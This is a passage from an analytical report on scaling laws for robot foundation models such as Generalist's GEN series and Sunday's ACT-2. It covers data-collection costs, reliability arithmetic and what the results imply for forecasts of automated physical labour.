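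A log-linear curve for success rates has the opposite limit, because success cannot exceed 100 per cent. In the lower-scoring configuration of *Open-HumanWAM*, each tenfold increase in data added about 16 percentage points to the success rate on new backgrounds. The model reached 58 per cent with 10,000 hours, so at that rate it would pass 100 per cent at between 4 and 5 million hours. The curve has to flatten before then, but the data so far do not show where.

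### The size threshold

Generalist reported that its 1-billion-parameter model stopped improving while larger ones continued to improve. In Xiaomi's tests, success rose with model size across three models, the smallest with nominally 2 billion parameters and the largest with 10 billion, and the paper reports no stall. Prediction error varied less across the three sizes than across different amounts of training data. The researchers concluded that a few billion parameters may already be enough for their dataset and that data is the main bottleneck.

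This result is hard to reconcile with a threshold at 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't test the stall that Generalist described. Xiaomi's smallest model has 2.6 billion parameters in total, well above the size that stalled. The experiment also used only 20,000 hours of data, about 7 per cent of GEN-0's collection, and a small network stalls only once it has more data than it can absorb. Xiaomi's smallest model had about 7,700 hours for each billion parameters. GEN-0's 7-billion-parameter model would have had about 39,000 after one pass through the full collection, and it was still improving. By this rough measure, none of Xiaomi's models had nearly enough data to stall, based on Generalist's results.

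The figure could be as high as 270,000 hours per billion parameters for GEN-0's smallest model. Generalist plots computation instead of hours, so it is unclear how much data the model had been trained on when it levelled off. Xiaomi could run a much better test. It has more than 100,000 hours of gripper recordings but used at most a fifth of them in its scaling experiments, citing the cost of computation. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on all of them would show whether the stall also occurs in models other than Generalist's.

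Total model size may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* reports that enlarging the part of the network that processes images raised the score on a water-pouring task from 0.66 to 0.81 to 0.90. Enlarging the part that generates movements did not help, and its largest version scored slightly worse. Two models with the same number of parameters could therefore stop improving at different points, depending on how the parameters are divided between these parts.

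### The claim to be first

In the GEN-0 announcement, Generalist claimed only to be the first to observe ossification in robotics, and qualified this with "to our knowledge". Five months later, the company made the broader claim that with GEN-0 "we showed for the first time that scaling laws exist in ...".

Two papers from 2024 contradict this. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) screened 327 papers, found scaling studies in about 13 per cent of them and concluded that success improved as a power law with data, model size and computation. Their evidence is uneven, because all the results on computation came from one paper and they accepted fits to as few as three data points, which a curve with three adjustable parameters can often match exactly. Still, they had asked the question and offered an answer, in what they called the first comprehensive study of it.

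*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* followed in October 2024 with new experiments. The researchers collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The shortfall from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects. They predicted that a robot would need training data from 1,191 pairs of environments and objects to score 0.99 at placing a computer mouse on its pad in a new setting.

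That study trained a separate model for each task, and Sartor and Thompson ran no robots of their own. Generalist pretrained a single model on hundreds of thousands of hours of varied activity and measured the benefit after post-training on 16 sets of tasks. Generalist can reasonably claim to be the first to report a power law at that scale.

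## What the results suggest for forecasts of automated physical labour

Forecasters who accept Generalist's power law could still disagree about how soon robots will automate physical labour. If robots improved slowly because data was scarce, and people wearing pincers can now produce that data for an hourly wage, robots should improve as spending rises, much as language models did. But 270,000 hours of data may be far too little for a general-purpose robot. Or the pace of automation may depend mostly on reliability, hardware and installation, in which case forecasters can infer little about jobs from a smooth curve of prediction errors.

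### How much data, and of what kind

Generalist expects each new generation of its models to master new, more complex tasks, and compares the step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 with the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Its lead investor, Radical Ventures, wrote that robot models are "poised to follow a similar trajectory" to language models.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known case that robots have far too little training data. Goldberg (2025) estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data. GEN-0 appeared ten weeks later with 31 years of recordings, and GEN-1 followed with more than 57. Goldberg's 100,000 years is still about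 1,750 times as much, and at 10,000 hours a week Generalist would need almost 1,700 years to close the gap.

Goldberg was counting video paired with a robot's own motion commands, which the pincers do not record. But he considered only teleoperation, simulation, internet video and robots already at work as sources of data, and left out wearable devices, which have grown fastest since. His comparison is also loose, because nobody has shown that a robot needs as many years of practice as a person would need to read a chatbot's training data. Eric Vishria of Benchmark, an investor in the household-robot startup Sunday, gave a gloomier figure when the company launched, saying, "We have about one-millionth of the data we need" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Eight months later Sunday's robot was folding laundry in unfamiliar rooms with 99 per cent success, so a single chore evidently needs far less data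 than his figure implies.

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disputes only how soon. He proposes using conventional engineering to put robots to work now and letting them gather data on the job. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting parcels. GEN-0 does not seem to have changed his mind. In January 2026, Goldberg and Euchner (2026), in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, still described a massive shortage of data. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) likewise called the cost and slowness of collecting robot data a significant bottleneck.

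Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, raises an objection that collecting more hours of data would not resolve. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture and store the right signal, and that they have no such technology for touch. He cites an experiment in which a woman with numbed fingertips took four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match. Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to match human hands within decades, and predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the same position in *Fortune* in February, after GEN-0 was announced. Brooks also has a commercial stake, since his current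 company builds wheeled warehouse robots.

Generalist's results do not contradict Brooks as directly as they might seem to, because his forecast concerns humanoids and GEN-0 ran on arms with simple grippers. He also quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who explains that towels and T-shirts are among the easier things to fold by machine because the job takes little force, the grip is visible to the camera, and a precision of one to three centimetres is enough. Robots that fold laundry well are therefore compatible with Brooks's argument. Tasks that depend on touch, such as lighting a match, would test it properly.

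### What more recordings would cost

Generalist's collection grew from 270,000 hours in November 2025 to over 500,000 in April 2026. That is about 11,000 hours a week, close to the rate the company had stated in November. If collection continues at 10,000 hours a week, halving GEN-0's prediction error would take about 16 years with a power-law exponent of 0.2, which requires 32 times the data. With an exponent of 0.1, it would require 1,024 times the data and take over 500 years. Halving the error within a few years would require much faster collection, a larger exponent or better methods.

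Collecting data faster mostly requires hiring more people. Generalist has not published its costs, but Sunday, which records people doing housework in instrumented gloves, offers a rough guide. It pays them up to $60 an hour, according to Sacra, and each glove costs about $200 to make, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). The table compares that top wage with an assumed wage of $10 an hour. It also assumes that a $400 pair of gloves lasts 1,000 hours, which adds 40 cents an hour.

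| Recording | Cost at $10 an hour | Cost at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-0's 270,000 hours | $2.8 million | $16 million |
| 8.4 million more hours (32 times GEN-0's data) | $87 million | $506 million |
| 276 million more hours (1,024 times) | $2.9 billion | $16.7 billion |

These sums leave out suppliers' margins, storage and computation. They also assume that every paid hour yields an hour of usable data, which is probably the bigger error. Ding Yan of the Chinese company Lumos Robotics estimated that matching GEN-0's collection would take at least 1,000 people well over half a year, and perhaps a full year, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. That is only five to ten usable hours per person per week. If those people were paid for 40 hours a week, each usable hour would cost four to eight times the hourly wage.

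Even then, at $10 an hour, the 32-fold expansion would cost roughly $350 million to $700 million, which is on the scale of Generalist's total funding. The thousandfold expansion would cost $11 billion to $23 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford but no startup could. Whether the data is worth buying depends on the exponent and on how far the error has to fall before a robot becomes useful. The next round of models suggests that halving the error may be the wrong target.

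### GEN-1 and the effect of small improvements

GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data for each task on which it reached 99 per cent success. It folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and a rival model, π0, and it could work faster than the people who had demonstrated the task. In some tests it matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data.

Additional data is unlikely to explain all of GEN-1's improvement. The collection of recordings had less than doubled, which under the power law would lower prediction error by about 6 per cent with an exponent of 0.1, or 12 per cent with 0.2. The average failure rate on three tasks fell much more, from 36 per cent to 1 per cent. Generalist also credits more computation, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), human guidance and new techniques for running the model, and says that GEN-1 is better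 described as a system than as a model. It published no test that adds these one at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the data contributed.

A small fall in error can go with a large gain in success, though. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports an example from the company's own model, ACT-2, which is a close comparison for GEN-0 because its pretraining data also comes from people wearing devices. In one series of tests, Sunday quadrupled the pretraining data, from an eighth of its better-quality recordings to half of them. The error fell by less than 5 per cent, from 0.0700 to 0.0668, while success at folding rose from 75.6 to 92.3 per cent. A power law drawn through those two errors would have an exponent of about 0.03, so halving the error would seem to require an impractical amount of data, but quadrupling the data was enough to cut failures by two-thirds.

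The same tests also show that a model's error is not enough to predict its success rate. A model pretrained on a quarter of the data, selected for quality, had an error of 0.0682 and succeeded 87.9 per cent of the time. Another, pretrained on half of the data without that selection, had the same error but succeeded 64.1 per cent of the time. Sunday fitted a separate straight line to each kind of data, and on both lines the success rate would exceed 100 per cent if the error fell a little further.

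Pretraining mattered most in unfamiliar surroundings. After the same post-training, every version Sunday tested succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time in familiar settings, including the one without pretraining. In new settings, the success rate was 14 per cent without pretraining, 90 per cent with about an eighth of the pretraining data and 100 per cent with all of it. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the difference between 90 and 100 per cent means little, but the rise from 14 to 90 per cent is too large to be luck.

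### ACT-2 in people's homes

Sunday reports that its robot, Memo, folded garments successfully in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1 per cent), in rooms new to the model and with no further training. The garments ranged from shorts to blouses but excluded socks and underwear. Sunday published the grading rules and a video of every attempt, which is much more than Generalist has done. Memo is slow, taking a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment.

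Sunday had promised home trials of its Memo robot for autumn 2026, and they began. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reported the first results on 4 December. Memo had gone to 20 homes, carried out 121 folding sessions and handled 1,860 garments, with no hardware failures. Sunday had originally planned for 50 households, and says the trial is continuing and has so far covered only laundry.

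For 99.8 per cent of the working time, nobody steered the robot remotely. This figure measures how rarely people took over and is not a success rate, since a badly folded shirt does not lower it. At the average speed Sunday measured in July, 1,860 garments would take about 72 hours, so people would have been in control for under nine minutes. That is impressive for a robot working in unfamiliar bedrooms, but 72 hours is less than four hours of folding per home, too little to reveal faults that occur once a month.

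### GEN-1.5 and the cost of teaching a task

Factories and households have many jobs that are too small or too varied to justify programming a robot. GEN-1.5 is relevant to these jobs because it reduces the work needed to add a task. Someone performs the task once with hand-held grippers, in 3 to 12 seconds, and the recording goes into the model's 30-second memory. The robot then tries to repeat the task, without any change to the model's weights.

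Across ten short, simple tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average. After ten training steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations), it succeeded 83 per cent of the time. Robot models have typically needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a task. Harvey (2026) points out in *Watch Once, Learn Fast* that a skill learned from one demonstration does not last, because the model's weights do not change. 极客公园 reported that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, was "cautiously optimistic" (in translation) but warned that the result depends on how closely the tasks resemble the pretraining data. Opening a jar is a common task, and a model pretrained on hundreds of thousands of hours of housework and factory work may have seen it many times.

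Generalist says that GEN-1.5 was still improving after more than eight months of pretraining and that the company does not yet see where the trend levels off. This is encouraging for optimists, but it is weak evidence for GEN-0's power law because Generalist changed the model's design and training methods along the way. The trend therefore combines the effects of data, computation and better methods. The cause of the improvement may matter to forecasters only because companies can order data and computation in advance, but not better methods.

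### Who has used these results in a forecast

Activant Capital, an investment firm, cited both GEN-0 and GEN-1 in a June 2026 report. It accepted the "phase transition" at 7 billion parameters without question and concluded that "more data + more compute = better, more predictable performance". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed Sunday's ACT-2 in *Import AI 466* without mentioning GEN-0. He expects robots to improve and spread faster if Sunday is right about generalization. No forecast seems to use Generalist's curve to estimate when any kind of work will be automated, which would be hard without the exponent.

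The forecasts that give dates are not based on these results. In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki thought that robots could handle objects at human speed, with at least 90 per cent general reliability, by the end of 2026. He expected this to come from several sources of progress and dismissed what he called the "data sweatshop model" as doomed. The results from Generalist and Sunday fall well short of that forecast. GEN-1.5 managed 83 per cent on easy tasks, and ACT-2 is reliable but takes over two minutes to fold a garment. Bessemer Venture Partners published a partner's prediction of "100,000x more robots on Earth in the next 10-20 years". Millions of robots are already in operation, so this would mean more than a dozen for every living person, which is hard to take as a serious estimate.

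### Three failures an hour

A robot that folds a box every 12.1 seconds without pausing would fold about 300 an hour. At a 99 per cent success rate, about three would fail. If each failure took a worker two minutes to fix, the failures would take up about six minutes of the worker's time every hour.

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Worker's time per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 60 minutes |
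| 99% | 3 | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 36 seconds |

A robot that is 90 per cent reliable would need a worker to watch it full-time, so the employer would save no labour, whereas at 99 per cent one worker could in principle look after ten robots, provided no two failed at once. Most of the economic value therefore comes from the last few percentage points of reliability. Generalist acknowledges that for some tasks robots would need to be more than 99 per cent reliable, or faster, to be useful.

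How much a failure matters depends on the work. The French company Gobano Robotics reports 99.5 per cent success at folding towels in an industrial laundry and 18 hours of operation without human help (Nikitas, 2026, *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*). Failures matter less there than in handling phones, because a crumpled towel can go back in the pile but a scratched phone cannot go to the customer.

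Errors also add up over long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and the robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it will finish without a mistake in only about 60 per cent of attempts. A robot that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better, and this ability may matter more than the success rate on any one step. Generalist has shown robots repeating short tasks for over an hour, but not doing different tasks through a working day.

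Few jobs consist of a single repeated motion. Generalist's 12.1 seconds cover only the time from the robot's first touch of the cardboard to the folded box, so about 300 boxes an hour is an upper limit. Someone still has to bring the flat cardboard, take away the folded boxes and deal with torn ones. To estimate how many packers a robot could replace, a forecaster would need to know how packers divide their hours among such tasks, and whether an employer could reorganize the work so that the robot's share forms one continuous block.

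The price of the machine also matters. Weave's laundry robot costs $7,999, or $449 a month, and 1X's humanoid Neo costs $20,000, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). On Weave's monthly plan, a household that folds 30 garments a week would pay about $3.45 per garment. The roboticist Ayanna Howard argues that consumers will want a home robot only once it can do enough different chores, according to 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026). An earlier Japanese folding machine sold for $16,000, and its maker filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

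Supply would limit the pace of automation even if the software worked perfectly, because companies have to build every robot, whereas they can copy a language model to a new data centre in an afternoon. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume that robots become able to do most manual work and ask how quickly factories and component makers could produce them.

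Supervision is the hardest of these costs to estimate, because it depends on what a robot does without being told to. Generalist presents improvisation as a strength of its models, and it does help them recover from mistakes, but the company also calls such behaviour "at times a liability". In a mild example from its account of GEN-1.5, models trained only to put one block into a bowl sometimes went on to sort the blocks by colour. In a warehouse, similar behaviour could put the wrong part in an order. Generalist found that models improvised more strongly when they had received fewer training steps on the task, so the robots that cost least to train may need the most supervision.
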